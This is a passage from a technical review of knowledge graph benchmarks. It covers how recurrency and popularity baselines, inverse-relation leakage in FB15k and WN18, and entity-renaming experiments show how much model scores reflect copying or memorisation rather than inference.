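The query is (Marta, plays for, ?, 10). The simplest rule gives 1 to every club she has played for and 0 to every other club, so four clubs tie. Dividing the last year she played for each club by the query year breaks the tie. Los Angeles Sol then gets 0.9, Umeå 0.8, Santa Cruz 0.4 and Vasco da Gama 0.2. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so any other formula that favours later years would produce the same list.

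Recency works less well for a query about who will win the German football league, the Bundesliga. Bayern Munich won five of the nine titles in the period, but Wolfsburg won the last one. A rule based on recency names Wolfsburg and a rule based on frequency names Bayern. The strict recurrency baseline covers both cases with one formula, in which k is a past time and t is the time of the query:

```
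weight of time k = 2^(λ × (k − t))

strict score = total weight of the times when the fact was true
               / total weight of all past times
```

The setting λ controls how fast old facts lose weight. If λ is 0, every year counts equally and the score is a plain frequency. If λ is 1, each year counts twice as much as the one before, so the latest year outweighs all earlier years together. Before the division, which does not change the order, Wolfsburg scores 0.50 and Bayern 0.35 when λ is 1, but Bayern scores 1.06 and Wolfsburg 0.71 when λ is 0.5.

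The strict baseline has nothing to offer when the subject has no history. The relaxed recurrency baseline therefore ignores the subject and counts how often each object has occurred with the relation:

```
relaxed score = number of facts (any subject, relation, object)
                / number of facts (any subject, relation, any object)
```

Aitana Bonmatí, another footballer, does not occur in the example graph. For her, the relaxed rule gives 4/9 to Umeå, 2/9 each to Vasco da Gama and Santa Cruz, and 1/9 to Los Angeles Sol. These scores measure only popularity, but that is useful for relations in which a fact does not repeat. Each person has only one place of death, for example, and on queries about it the strict rule had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.007, while the relaxed rule had 0.175.

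The combined recurrency baseline adds the two scores together:

```
combined score = α × strict score + (1 − α) × relaxed score
```

Gastinger and colleagues choose λ and α separately for each relation by trying 14 values of one and 13 of the other on a validation set, data held back for choosing settings. They do no other training. The best results came with an α of 0.99 or more, so popularity mostly breaks ties and ranks answers that have no history.

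### Recurrency degree and the comparison with 11 methods

The recurrency degree of a dataset is the share of test facts that already occurred, identically except for the date, at an earlier time. The direct recurrency degree counts only facts that were also true at the immediately preceding time step. Gastinger and colleagues computed both for five datasets and compared their rule with 11 published forecasting methods. GDELT records news events at 15-minute intervals, while YAGO and WIKI hold yearly facts such as who plays for which club. The last two columns give the mean reciprocal rank:

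| Dataset | Recurrency degree | Direct recurrency degree | Combined rule | Best of the 11 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | 64.9% | 2.2% | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| YAGO | 92.7% | 92.7% | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| WIKI | 87.0% | 85.6% | 0.815 | 0.823 |
| ICEWS14 | 52.4% | 10.5% | 0.372 | 0.474 |
| ICEWS18 | 50.4% | 10.8% | 0.287 | 0.337 |

The rule came first on GDELT and YAGO and third on WIKI. On YAGO, every test fact that had occurred before had also been true the previous year, so repeating the latest answer was nearly always enough. The few remaining queries include deaths and prize winners, which are hard to predict from the graph, so a better method could hardly score higher on YAGO. On GDELT, facts seldom recur within 15 minutes but often recur eventually, and the strict rule scored between 0.121 and 0.237, depending on λ.

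The ICEWS results are better evidence that the graph methods do more than repeat. Eight of the ten methods with comparable figures beat the rule on ICEWS14, as did nine of 11 on ICEWS18. This fits the split scores in the MESH paper, where RE-GCN correctly answered many queries about new events. That paper reports fewer repeated events in ICEWS14, perhaps because it used another version of the dataset or a shorter history. Popularity probably explains few of RE-GCN's correct answers about new events. On ICEWS14, adding popularity to the strict rule raised Hits@10 only from 48.4% to 51.8%, while RE-GCN reached 62.7%. But other regularities might help RE-GCN. For example, two governments that have often consulted each other are also likely to criticise each other. Neither recurrency rule uses facts about the same pair under another relation.

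All 11 methods work on the graph itself. Researchers have also compared frequency and recency rules with language models, in experiments that rename the entities. On ICEWS14, Akgül and colleagues measured a Hits@10 of 52.7% for Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning, close to the combined rule's 51.8%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different evaluation programs.

### EdgeBank and its successors

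In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (2022), Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues tried an even simpler rule on changing networks that have no relation types, such as emails between employees or flights between airports. Their rule, EdgeBank, lists every pair that has had a link and predicts a link only for pairs on the list. A second version drops pairs that have had no link within a recent window of the same length as the test period.

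Under the usual test, EdgeBank beat complex trained models on several of the 13 networks, including Enron emails and food trade between countries. It was helped by how the test creates pairs without a link, which make up half of the items. Researchers normally take a real link and replace its destination at random. Most networks link only a small fraction of possible pairs, so a random pair is rarely on EdgeBank's list and the rule correctly rejects it. Poursafaei and colleagues compare this to predicting that no plane will fly between the North and South Poles this week, when it would be more useful to know whether a regular commuter flight will be cancelled.

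A harder test draws its wrong answers from pairs that were linked in the training period but are not linked at the time of the query. The version of EdgeBank that remembers every past link did much worse on this test because it accepts all such pairs. The version that remembers only recent links still beat all five trained models on five networks. A high score on the usual test may therefore show only that a model can tell familiar pairs from random ones. To do well on the harder test, a model must predict when a familiar link will return.

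Recent papers disagree about whether EdgeBank is still a useful baseline. *Base3* (2025) counts it among the simplest competitive baselines, especially where links often recur. *HyperEvent* (2025) argues that it now scores well below trained models on several datasets, and that comparing new models with a weak baseline makes them look better than they are.

Pollard (2026), in *EdgeReMIND*, responded to the limits of EdgeBank and the recurrency baseline by building a stronger memory rule. It gives each candidate 15 numbers, such as how often the exact triple has occurred, how often the subject and object have had any link, and how often and how recently the object has occurred with the relation. It then multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up. Training adjusts only the weights, with a separate set for each relation. Pollard tested the rule on TGB 2.0, a collection of eight large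 temporal graphs, and it had the highest mean reciprocal rank reported on six of them. Four of the eight are knowledge graphs:

| Dataset | EdgeBank (better version) | Recurrency baseline | Pollard's rule | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallpedia | 0.353 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.612 |
| polecat | 0.056 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.228 |
| icews | 0.020 | 0.211 | 0.269 | 0.187 |
| wikidata | 0.535 | ran out of memory | 0.640 | none finished |

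Some of the six first places are more informative than others. On the three largest graphs, which include wikidata, no graph model finished within the benchmark's limits on memory and time, so the only competitor was EdgeBank. The lead on smallpedia is tiny. The result on icews is more striking, because the rule scored 0.269 with its starting weights and training them raised this only to 0.270. Memory is clearly not enough on another of the benchmark's graphs, a network of software projects, where Pollard's rule scored 0.501 and a trained model called STHN scored 0.731.

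RE-GCN beat the recurrency baseline on ICEWS14 but lost to it on TGB 2.0's ICEWS dataset, where RE-GCN scored 0.182 and the baseline 0.211. A model can therefore outscore a rule on one dataset but not on another, even when both contain the same kind of event. Pollard acknowledges that the new rule cannot generalise to novel patterns, so its first-place results show how much of these benchmarks a system can answer from repetition and popularity.

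### Reversed facts in graphs without dates

In a graph without dates, a test fact cannot repeat a training fact exactly, but a training fact can contain the same information in another form. This happened in two datasets that researchers used for years as standard tests: FB15k, a part of Freebase, and WN18, a part of the English word database WordNet. An example from FB15k is this pair of triples:

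```
(A Room With A View, directed by, James Ivory)
(James Ivory, director of film, A Room With A View)
```

Freebase added facts that can be stated in reverse as pairs, one for each direction. The makers of FB15k divided the triples at random, so one half of a pair often ended up in the training set and the other in the test set. WN18 has similar pairs, such as (feline, hyponym, cat) and (cat, hypernym, feline). A hypernym is a more general term, and a hyponym is a more specific one. A model that has learned that the two relations are the reverse of each other can answer the test query by reversing a training fact. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) point out in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* that this situation would not arise in practice, because nobody needs to predict a fact whose reverse is already in the graph.

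Toutanova and Chen drew attention to the problem in 2015 in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*. In FB15k, 80.9% of the test triples joined two entities already linked directly in the training set, in either direction and through any relation. In WN18, the figure was 94.0%. Akrami and colleagues later counted only exact reversals and found them for 70.3% of the test triples in FB15k and 93.2% in WN18.

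In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) measured how well a program could score using reversal alone. The program looks for pairs of relations in which the facts of one usually have a reversed partner in the other. Some partners are in the validation and test sets, which hold about 18% of the triples in FB15k, so the program accepts two relations as opposites if at least about 81% of the facts have a partner. For each query, it looks for a reversed fact and ranks the matching entity first. If it finds none, it gives the correct answer a random rank.

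Akrami and colleagues cite a Hits@1 of 68.9% on FB15k for this rule. Dettmers and colleagues later corrected an error in their program and reported 65.8% on FB15k and 95.3% on WN18. A similar rule by Akrami and colleagues reached 71.6% on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18. The best embedding models they ran, which learn a list of numbers for each entity and relation, reached 73.8% and 94.6%.

### Scores after the repair

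Toutanova and Chen made a harder dataset from FB15k, now known as FB15k-237. They kept the 401 most frequent relations and then only one from each group of duplicates or opposites, which left 237. They also deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities had a direct link in the training set. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR by removing opposite relations from WN18, which reduced 18 relations to 11. Akrami and colleagues ran the same systems on the old and new datasets, with these results for Hits@1:

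| System | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | 71.6% | 1.1% | 96.4% | 34.8% |
| TransE | 26.9% | 19.1% | 31.1% | 5.1% |
| ComplEx | 59.5% | 15.9% | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| RotatE | 73.8% | 23.9% | 94.4% | 42.5% |
| TuckER | 72.9% | 26.2% | 94.6% | 42.8% |

TransE is the oldest of the four embedding models. ComplEx scored more than twice as high as TransE on FB15k but lower on FB15k-237, so its apparent advance depended on redundant facts. About 95% of the FB15k test triples on which ComplEx beat TransE by Hits@1 had a reversed or duplicate triple in the training set.

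The fall in scores probably overstates how much the models had relied on leaked answers, because repairing FB15k also removed legitimate evidence. For example, many people die in the town where they were born, so a known birthplace helps predict a place of death. FB15k-237 leaves out such test queries because the training data already links the person and the town. Toutanova and Chen recognised that such links could be available in a realistic case, but excluded these queries to be sure of removing the trivial ones.

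WN18RR, by contrast, still has a good deal of leakage because it contains symmetric relations, which hold in both directions. If "begin" belongs to the same group of verbs as "start", then "start" belongs to the same group as "begin". About a third of the test triples have their reverse in the training set, which explains the reversal rule's 34.8%. If RotatE answered 97% of those triples correctly, its overall score of 42.5% would mean that it was right on only about 15% of the rest.

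Popularity also remains a useful shortcut on FB15k-237. Toutanova and Chen tested a model that used only how often each entity occurs as the subject or object of each relation. It scored a mean reciprocal rank of 0.235, compared with 0.266 for their best embedding model. TuckER later widened the gap by reaching 0.355. According to Rossi and colleagues, such a rule does well because a few entities occur in a large share of test facts, so a model can score well by focusing on those entities and ignoring most of the graph.

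FB15k-237 still includes some queries that require almost no prediction. One relation connects travel destinations to the months for which Freebase has climate data. Every destination has a climate in every month, so the answer is always the same twelve months, and TransE has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.98 on this relation.

### The repaired datasets in 2025 and 2026

Both repaired datasets are still widely used. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes them as standard testbeds, and *TRIAGE* (2026) presents FB15k-237 as a correction that makes the evaluation measure "inference rather than memorization". The correction prevents models from relying on memorised reverse facts in FB15k-237, but language models also use other knowledge from their training text, which no repair of the graph can remove.

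*DuetGraph* (2025) found signs of memorisation in WN18RR. Two methods that use BERT, an older language model, to process descriptions of the entities did unusually well on WN18RR but poorly on other datasets. This may be because BERT has good general knowledge of English words, which are the subject of WordNet, or because it had already seen the descriptions in training. To check, the paper measured how well BERT predicts the hardest words in each description, and more than 70% of the descriptions appeared to be memorised. This does not establish that BERT had memorised the test triples, but a description can contain the answer. If a definition of "cat" begins with "feline mammal", a model that has memorised it has little left to infer about what kind of animal a cat is.

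Graph models that are pretrained on several graphs and then tested on a new one can have a similar problem. *SEMMA* (2025) found triples from the pretraining data in the test data of some benchmarks. Its model still beat the earlier ULTRA on the 22 graphs that remained after the paper excluded every affected dataset, so the leak had not produced the lead. But many of the usual benchmarks come from the same few sources, including Freebase and WordNet, so the paper calls for new ones from other domains.

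The benchmarks also have smaller flaws. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) excluded 210 of the 3,134 test triples in WN18RR because they contain an entity that never occurs in the training set. An embedding model can't have learned anything about such an entity, so its failure on these triples reveals little about its ability to infer. FB15k-237 has only 28 such triples out of 20,466, but about a quarter of its eligible test queries also occur in the validation set with other correct answers, compared with 4% in WN18RR.

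### Equal scores, different answers

A rule that matches a model's score shows that the score doesn't require inference. It doesn't show that the model uses the rule. On FB15k, the reversal rule of Dettmers and colleagues and their own embedding model, ConvE, have almost the same mean reciprocal rank but behave very differently:

| System | Mean reciprocal rank | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | Average rank |
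|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rule | 0.660 | 65.8% | 66.0% | 2,501 |
| ConvE | 0.657 | 55.8% | 83.1% | 51 |

The rule either finds a reversed fact and ranks the answer at or near the top, or guesses at random among almost 15,000 entities. ConvE ranks the answer first less often, but seldom ranks it far down. It must have learned something about the queries for which the rule finds nothing, but it missed some answers that reversal would have found. Toutanova and Chen had noticed the same weakness in earlier embedding models. A simple model that used only direct links scored 0.779 on FB15k, while the embedding model DistMult scored 0.555 even with 500 numbers for each entity.

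Poursafaei and colleagues compared where five trained models succeed and fail with where the EdgeBank version that remembers everything does. CAWN's results followed EdgeBank's most closely, and its score fell the most when the wrong answers became harder. DyRep's results followed EdgeBank's least closely, and its score fell the least when the wrong answers came from past links. This fits the idea that CAWN relied more on memory, but five models are too few to establish a general pattern.

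Gastinger and colleagues examined mistakes on YAGO where the correct answer had been true the year before but the model's top-ranked answer had never been true for that subject and relation. RE-GCN made 525 such mistakes, CEN (a related graph model) 286, xERTE 149 and TimeTraveler 34. In 147 of its 149 mistakes, xERTE returned the entity named in the query, for example predicting that John is married to John. TimeTraveler sometimes chose the wrong kind of entity, such as a football ground as a player for Derby County. In the examples the researchers examined, RE-GCN and CEN named real clubs, but not the club where the footballer had played the year before.

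Even RE-GCN made these mistakes on only 1.3% of the about 40,000 queries that YAGO's 20,026 test facts yield. Those queries can account for at most 0.013 of the 0.085 gap between its mean reciprocal rank and the strict rule's higher one. Since the strict rule gains almost nothing from new facts, most of the gap must come from queries where RE-GCN's first choice was wrong now but had been true earlier, such as a player's former club. RE-GCN may therefore have relied heavily on the past and still scored below the rule, because it often picked the wrong past fact.

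## What changes when entity names are removed or shuffled

Researchers can better judge whether a model uses a particular shortcut by changing the input and measuring how the model's accuracy changes. Comparing scores alone cannot settle the question. One such experiment keeps every link in the graph but renames the entities. The training data may have stated that Tavrin Ferries met in Tavrin in 2025, but remembering this doesn't help the model if the query calls the company "entity 0" or "Ilan Brock".

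Renaming blocks two of the four routes to an answer. The model cannot recall a stored fact about an entity it cannot identify, and it cannot guess the meeting place from the word "Tavrin" in the company's name. Copying still works because the most frequent or most recent object is the same town under a new name, and inference still works because the company still meets where its chair lives. If accuracy falls after renaming, the model was using the names in some way. If accuracy stays the same, the model does not need the names, but it may be either copying or inferring.

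### Numbers in place of names

Lee and colleagues, whose prompts number the possible answers, also tried replacing every entity and relation with an index number. The ferry prompt then looks like this:

```
2021: [0, 0, 0. 1]
2022: [0, 0, 1. 2]
2023: [0, 0, 1. 2]
2025: [0, 0,
```

In each line, the first number in the brackets stands for Tavrin Ferries and the second for "meets in". The third is the answer label the model must produce, and the last stands for the town. The model gets no indication that the data concerns ferries, meetings or towns.

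They ran GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, on both kinds of prompt and found that its Hits@1 differed by about 0.4 points on average. These are the single-step results when the prompt held past facts with the same subject as the query:

| Dataset | Hits@1 with names | Hits@1 with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| WIKI | 0.607 | 0.610 |
| ICEWS14 | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.149 | 0.160 |
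| ACLED-CD22 | 0.293 | 0.364 |

Scores were at least as high with numbers as with names on all five datasets, but the difference on the last, ACLED-CD22, is far larger than the average. This dataset records battles and attacks on civilians in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique, and Lee and colleagues created it partly to find out whether models draw on prior knowledge. GPT-J scored seven points higher without the names. The test set has only 222 facts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is no sign that knowledge of Mozambique helped.

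GPT-3.5, by contrast, scored higher with names than with numbers on ICEWS14, with a Hits@1 of 18.6% compared with 16.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, may help a model use information it has learned about the names. Even with names, though, GPT-3.5 scored below a rule that picks the most frequent answer in the history, which reached 24.3%.

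The study also compared the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, working from numbered prompts, with that frequency rule and with a rule that picks the most recent answer. It reports that the model's Hits@1 was 10 to 28% higher than the better rule's, in relative terms. This range fits the multi-step results on the two ICEWS datasets, but other results fall outside it:

| Dataset and setting | Frequency rule | Recency rule | GPT-NeoX |
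|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14, multi-step | 0.222 | 0.151 | 0.247 |
| ICEWS18, multi-step | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| ICEWS14, single-step | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.324 |
| ICEWS18, single-step | 0.141 | 0.120 | 0.196 |
| WIKI, single-step | 0.549 | 0.701 | 0.721 |
| YAGO, single-step | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.787 |

In the single-step setting, GPT-NeoX's relative leads on the ICEWS datasets were 33% and 39%. On YAGO it scored ten points below the recency rule, which is unsurprising because most facts in that graph carry over from one year to the next.

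GPT-NeoX's lead over the rules on ICEWS also shrinks when more of the ranking is counted. On ICEWS14, its single-step Hits@10 was 56.5%, compared with 53.6% for the recency rule. On ICEWS18, it was only half a point ahead of the frequency rule. The model and the rules draw on the same entities in the history, so the model's advantage lay mainly in which one it ranked first.

These results are good evidence against recall from the weights. A model that sees only index numbers cannot recall what a particular government did in 2014, yet GPT-J scored as well with numbers as with names. The results do not rule out copying, because the model can only choose answers that appear in the history, a restriction that Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A model that beats frequency and recency separately could still be copying by a mixture of the two, favouring answers that are both common and recent.

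Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the dates from the prompt and could fall further when they also shuffled the order of the facts. GPT-NeoX may have learned a more complex pattern from the sequence, as they propose, but a program that copied recent answers more often than old ones would also do worse on a shuffled list.

### Countries that swap names

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, but their queries give the entities and leave out the relation. An example is the question of what will happen between Russia and Ukraine in Donbas in 2026. The model chooses from 42 relations, such as "retreat (ceasefire)". The facts come from POLECAT, a database of political events, and cover January 2018 to July 2024. Most entities combine a country with a sector, such as "Canada (GOV)" for the Canadian government.

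Much of this news could be in the models' training text, so the researchers made a version of the data in which they swapped country names. If France becomes Peru, the change applies to every fact, including those that give France as the location of an event. In a second version, they also swapped the names of relations, so a protest might be labelled a ceasefire.

Swapping entity names is in one respect a harder test than replacing them with numbers. If France is renamed Peru, a model that relied on its knowledge of Peru would apply it to France and make mistakes, whereas a number has no associations. But swapping also preserves more information, because the model can still tell that the entity is a country.

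The nine models had between 4 and 20 billion parameters. For each of about 5,500 test facts, they received the 100 most recent earlier facts that passed the filters in use. The three filters kept facts that shared an entity, a location or a context (such as "military") with the query. The researchers used all eight combinations of these filters, from none to all three.

Across all models and settings, swapping the countries changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +1.4 percentage points. Ahrabian and colleagues observe that the models that write out a chain of thought generally lost a little accuracy and the others generally gained a little. With all three filters on, eight of the nine models did slightly better after the swap, and the average change across all nine was +0.2 points. With no filter, eight of the nine did worse, and the average change was −0.9 points. These effects are small, but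 they are what one would expect if models rely on what they know about a country when the prompt contains little about it.

Swapping the relations too had much larger effects, in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent with only the entity filter on, for five of the nine models:

| Model | Real names | Countries swapped | Countries and relations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 40.6 | 40.3 | 39.0 |
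| Gemma-3-12B | 40.0 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.7 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.2 | 12.8 | 20.0 |

One possible explanation for better predictions with the wrong labels is that each model tends to choose some labels regardless of the history. After the swap, those labels stand for other events, and if one of them now stands for a very common event, the same tendency produces more correct answers. A different random swap could then raise other models' scores. DeepSeek's model also often gave answers in the wrong format, which partly explains its low accuracy with the real names.

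With only the entity filter on, none of the nine models in the table matched a rule that names the most frequent relation in the same 100 facts. The rule's accuracy was 43.3%, and the best model's was 40.6%. Without any filter, the best model scored 29.9% and the rule 26.5%. The 100 facts are then the latest events anywhere in the world, so the rule gives almost the same answer to every query at a given time, while a model can give more weight to facts about the countries in the query. In the other seven settings, the best model beat the rule only when the location filter was used alone.

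Graph models that Ahrabian and colleagues trained on earlier years beat the frequency rule on the last two years of the test set. They scored between 48 and 50%, compared with at most 46.9% for the rule and 43.4% for the best language model. A lack of world knowledge does not seem to explain the language models' lower scores. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 1.4 points lower than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has only four billion parameters.

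The swap therefore makes it unlikely that the models' correct answers came from memorised facts about particular countries. But counting relations usually worked better than asking a model, so the correct answers are weak evidence that the models inferred anything.

### Renaming graphs that come with descriptions

In both forecasting studies, the models were given a list of past facts. Sakai and colleagues studied graphs without dates, in which each entity has a short text description. They trained four existing methods on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and Wikidata5m, which has about 4.6 million entities. Two, SimKGC and kNN-KGE, score the entities in the graph as candidate answers. The other two, KGT5 and GenKGC, write out the name of the answer. All four build on small language models from around 2019, such as BERT.

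The researchers trained each method twice, once from the language model's pre-trained weights and once from random weights. A model with random weights has had no training before it is trained on the graph, so the difference between the two scores measures what pre-training contributed.

They then changed the names and descriptions in four ways. Suppose the graph describes Mira Doss with the sentence "Mira Doss chairs Tavrin Ferries". Her place in the graph stays the same, but the text attached to it changes:

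| Condition | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mira Doss | Mira Doss chairs Tavrin Ferries |
| Virtual world | Kelland | Kelland chairs Ilan Brock |
| Anonymised entities | osm raeti | osm raeti chairs lun tekar |
| Inconsistent descriptions | Kelland | Kelland is a town with a harbour |
| Fully anonymised | osm raeti | etla nirso kae mtu rilon |

In the virtual world, entities exchange names and the program updates their descriptions to match, so the text is absurd but still agrees with the graph. Anonymised entities have random strings for names, and the program again updates the descriptions. With inconsistent descriptions, the text is true of the real Kelland but false of the entity that now has this name in the graph. A variant moves only the descriptions. Full anonymisation leaves no readable text.

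The same changes can apply to relations, but the program avoids swaps that would leave the facts about an entity unchanged. For example, the mathematician Johann Bernoulli was born and died in Basel, so exchanging "was born in" and "died in" would not change the facts about him.

On the original data, all the methods did better with pre-trained weights than with random ones. Scores fell when the researchers changed the entity names, which suggests that knowledge of the real entities had helped. When they changed the names and made the descriptions inconsistent or unreadable, the advantage of pre-training largely disappeared, and models with random weights did about as well or better. On Wikidata5m, where only SimKGC produced results, pre-training made a significant difference only when both names and descriptions were intact.

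Sakai and colleagues conclude that language models acquire the ability to infer missing links in pre-training, but that most of the improvement comes from the text. Their explanation supports the second claim better than the first. They suggest that pre-trained models kept an advantage in the virtual world and with anonymised entities because they had learned to read. If a description contains the answer, a model that can read can extract it without having to infer the link. This was possible for 15.3% of the test answers in WN18RR, 4.5% in FB15k-237 and 4.6% in Wikidata5m.

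Pre-trained models may also have recalled some facts despite the renaming. The program replaces names in the descriptions but leaves the other words unchanged, and a distinctive definition can identify its subject without the name. For example, a text about a small domesticated feline that catches mice is recognisably about cats, even if it calls them "osm raeti". The advantage that pre-trained models kept in these two conditions may therefore come from both reading the descriptions and remembering facts from pre-training.

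The pre-trained version of KGT5 failed to learn the renamed WN18RR however long training continued, although the version with random weights made progress. Random strings are hard for a method that has to spell out its answers, but KGT5 also failed in the virtual world, where the names are ordinary words. Sakai and colleagues think that the associations the model had already learned interfered with learning new ones. If so, a model can do worse after renaming because of associations it learned earlier, even if it had not used them to answer the original queries.

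Renaming relations made little difference to any of the methods. One reason may be that many entities occur with only one relation (58% of those in WN18RR and 13% in FB15k-237), so a model can often guess the answer from the entity alone. The methods also trained on the renamed data and could learn what each new label meant, whereas the models that Ahrabian and colleagues tested had to work this out from one prompt.

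### The comparison with TransE

The paper also compares the language models with TransE, the oldest of the embedding models that Akrami and colleagues tested. TransE does not use names or descriptions, so renaming cannot affect it. Sakai and colleagues report that the language-model methods did no better than TransE, and sometimes worse, when they could not use pre-trained knowledge. For example, kNN-KGE had a Hits@10 of 42.6% on the fully anonymised WN18RR, while *DuetGraph* gives 52.8% for TransE on the same graph.

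Hits@10 favours TransE here. On WN18RR, TransE often ranks the right answer in the top ten but ranks it first only 1.4% of the time (Hits@1 in the same table). A comparison by Hits@1 might therefore give a different result.

DuetGraph, a more recent graph model that also uses no text, has a Hits@10 of 69.9% on WN18RR and 62.4% on FB15k-237, compared with 54.4% and 41.4% for KGT5, which does use text. The links in these graphs clearly contain enough information to answer many of the queries without names, but the language-model methods made limited use of it.

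Based on these results, Sakai and colleagues recommend that tests of inference leave out descriptions and avoid pre-trained weights. Such tests would isolate what a method can infer from the graph. But they would be of little use for judging the language models that people use, which are all pre-trained and learn to read during pre-training.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Names made almost no difference in the two forecasting studies but a considerable difference in the study of static graphs. This is probably because the models had different information left to use once the names were gone. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because the forecasting results hold for GPT-J as well as for models from 2025.

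In the forecasting studies, the prompt could hold up to 100 past facts, usually about the entities in the query. A model can continue such a record without the entities' names. For example, if the record shows that entity 0 has met twice in place 2 and once in place 1, the real names add little to the prediction.

Sakai and colleagues tested the opposite case in a smaller experiment, prompting Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B without training them on the graph. Each prompt contained 100 candidate answers and five example facts that a search program had chosen for their similarity to the query. The models did well with the original names and much worse when the entities were renamed, but changing only the descriptions had little effect. The researchers point out that the models had not been told how the names had changed, so they could not be expected to do better than chance. Although the drop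 was therefore expected, it still indicates that the original scores depended on knowledge of the real entities. It cannot show that the models were unable to make inferences, because five loosely related facts gave them little to infer from.

The trained methods fall between these two cases. In the virtual world, they could still use the renamed descriptions and the links they had trained on, so they lost only part of their performance. They lost more when the descriptions no longer matched the graph.

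This explanation also fits the small differences between filters in the POLECAT study, where swapping countries did the most harm when the prompt held the least relevant history. Testing it properly would require running the same queries with real and changed names while shortening the history step by step. If the explanation is right, real names should help more as the history shrinks.

Equal averages also don't prove that a model ignores names when it has them. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 queries correctly with names and 30 without them. It could have recalled five of the answers when it had the names, then missed those five without them but got five others right, perhaps because misleading associations had disappeared. Neither forecasting study reports how many individual answers changed, so their averages could hide some recall.

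### Legitimate cues that renaming removes

A fall in accuracy after renaming does not necessarily show that the model had memorised the answers, because names also carry information that a careful human forecaster would use without remembering the answer. The name "Tavrin Ferries" suggests a transport company, which is more likely to receive a licence than to grant one. Replacing the name with a random string removes this clue and also prevents the model from recalling facts about the company, so either change could explain the lower score.

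The objection does little to weaken the forecasting results, because accuracy there barely fell. It matters more for *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026), where renaming entities lowered scores on one of two datasets. Efeoglu and Paschke tested whether five models with up to eight billion parameters could tell a relation from its inverse, such as "child" from "father". Each question gives a sentence and asks for the relation from one person or thing to another. The options are the right relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. One example sentence mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage.

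The researchers repeated the questions with invented names, so that Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez, and then with XXX and YYY in place of the two names. The table gives average F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a model's choices of a relation that are right with the share of that relation's cases that the model finds.

| Dataset and prompt | Real names | Invented names | XXX and YYY |
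|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel, relations defined | 46.7 | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| FewRel, relations not defined | 42.5 | 39.6 | 37.7 |
| TekGen, relations defined | 55.9 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| TekGen, relations not defined | 55.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |

The differences from the results with real names are all statistically significant on FewRel, but none is on TekGen at the usual 5% level. The FewRel result is consistent with the models using facts they had already learned about some of these people, but Efeoglu and Paschke say it isn't direct evidence of memorisation. The software that replaced the names missed some of them, and nobody counted how many or checked whether the new sentences kept their meaning. For example, if the relation is "mother" and the software gives the mother a man's name, the question becomes confusing even for a model that has learned nothing about the original person.

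One result suggests that something like this happened. When the question asked for the relation in the reverse direction and defined the options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.6 on FewRel with real names, 14.4 with invented names and 53.4 with the placeholders XXX and YYY. If the model had only lost its knowledge of the people, XXX should have lowered the score at least as much as an invented name like "Devin Rodriguez", so the invented names must have caused some extra difficulty. Not all the other models followed this pattern, so it may be specific to this model and prompt.

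Another weakness of the scores, unrelated to names, is that a model can be marked wrong for giving a relation in the opposite direction from the expected answer. This could explain why models scored below 3 in some conditions, although random guessing among three options would be right about a third of the time. For example, the expected relation from Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", presumably because Aage is Bohr's child. In a knowledge graph, however, the triple with Aage as subject and Niels Bohr as object has the relation "father", so a model that followed this convention would be marked wrong even if it had correctly identified how the two are related.

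More careful renaming could meet part of the objection. Each replacement could match the original's entity type and any attribute the relation depends on, so that one woman's name replaces another and a port replaces a port. The country swap in POLECAT already partly does this. Researchers could also ask people to answer a sample of the renamed questions. If people still answer correctly from the text and the model does not, the missing cues are a less likely explanation for the model's fall in accuracy.

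## How word overlap gives away answers in question answering

Renaming removes several clues at once, from remembered facts about a company to the hint in the word "Ferries". Researchers who work on question answering have looked more closely at one kind of clue, the words that a question shares with something else. This lexical overlap can give an answer away in three places:

| Overlap between | Example | What the model can do |
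|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer | "Who makes the Apple Watch?" Answer: Apple | Repeat a word from the product's name |
| Question and passage | "Which character is vegan?" Passage: "Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years" | Find the word "vegan" and copy the nearest name |
| Test question and training question | Test: "who plays max voice in a goofy movie". Training: "who does max voice in a goofy movie" | Give the answer it learned in training, Jason Marsden |

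As with renaming, the best evidence comes from changing the shared words while keeping the fact the same. Many studies instead sort existing questions by overlap and compare the groups. This is less conclusive because questions with more overlap may also be about better-known subjects.

### Guessable answers in the LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which a model fills in the missing word of a sentence such as "Dante was born in ...". Many of the facts come from Wikidata. The early language model BERT did about as well as a knowledge base that a program had extracted from text known to contain the facts. The paper presented this as evidence that BERT had stored relational knowledge in training.

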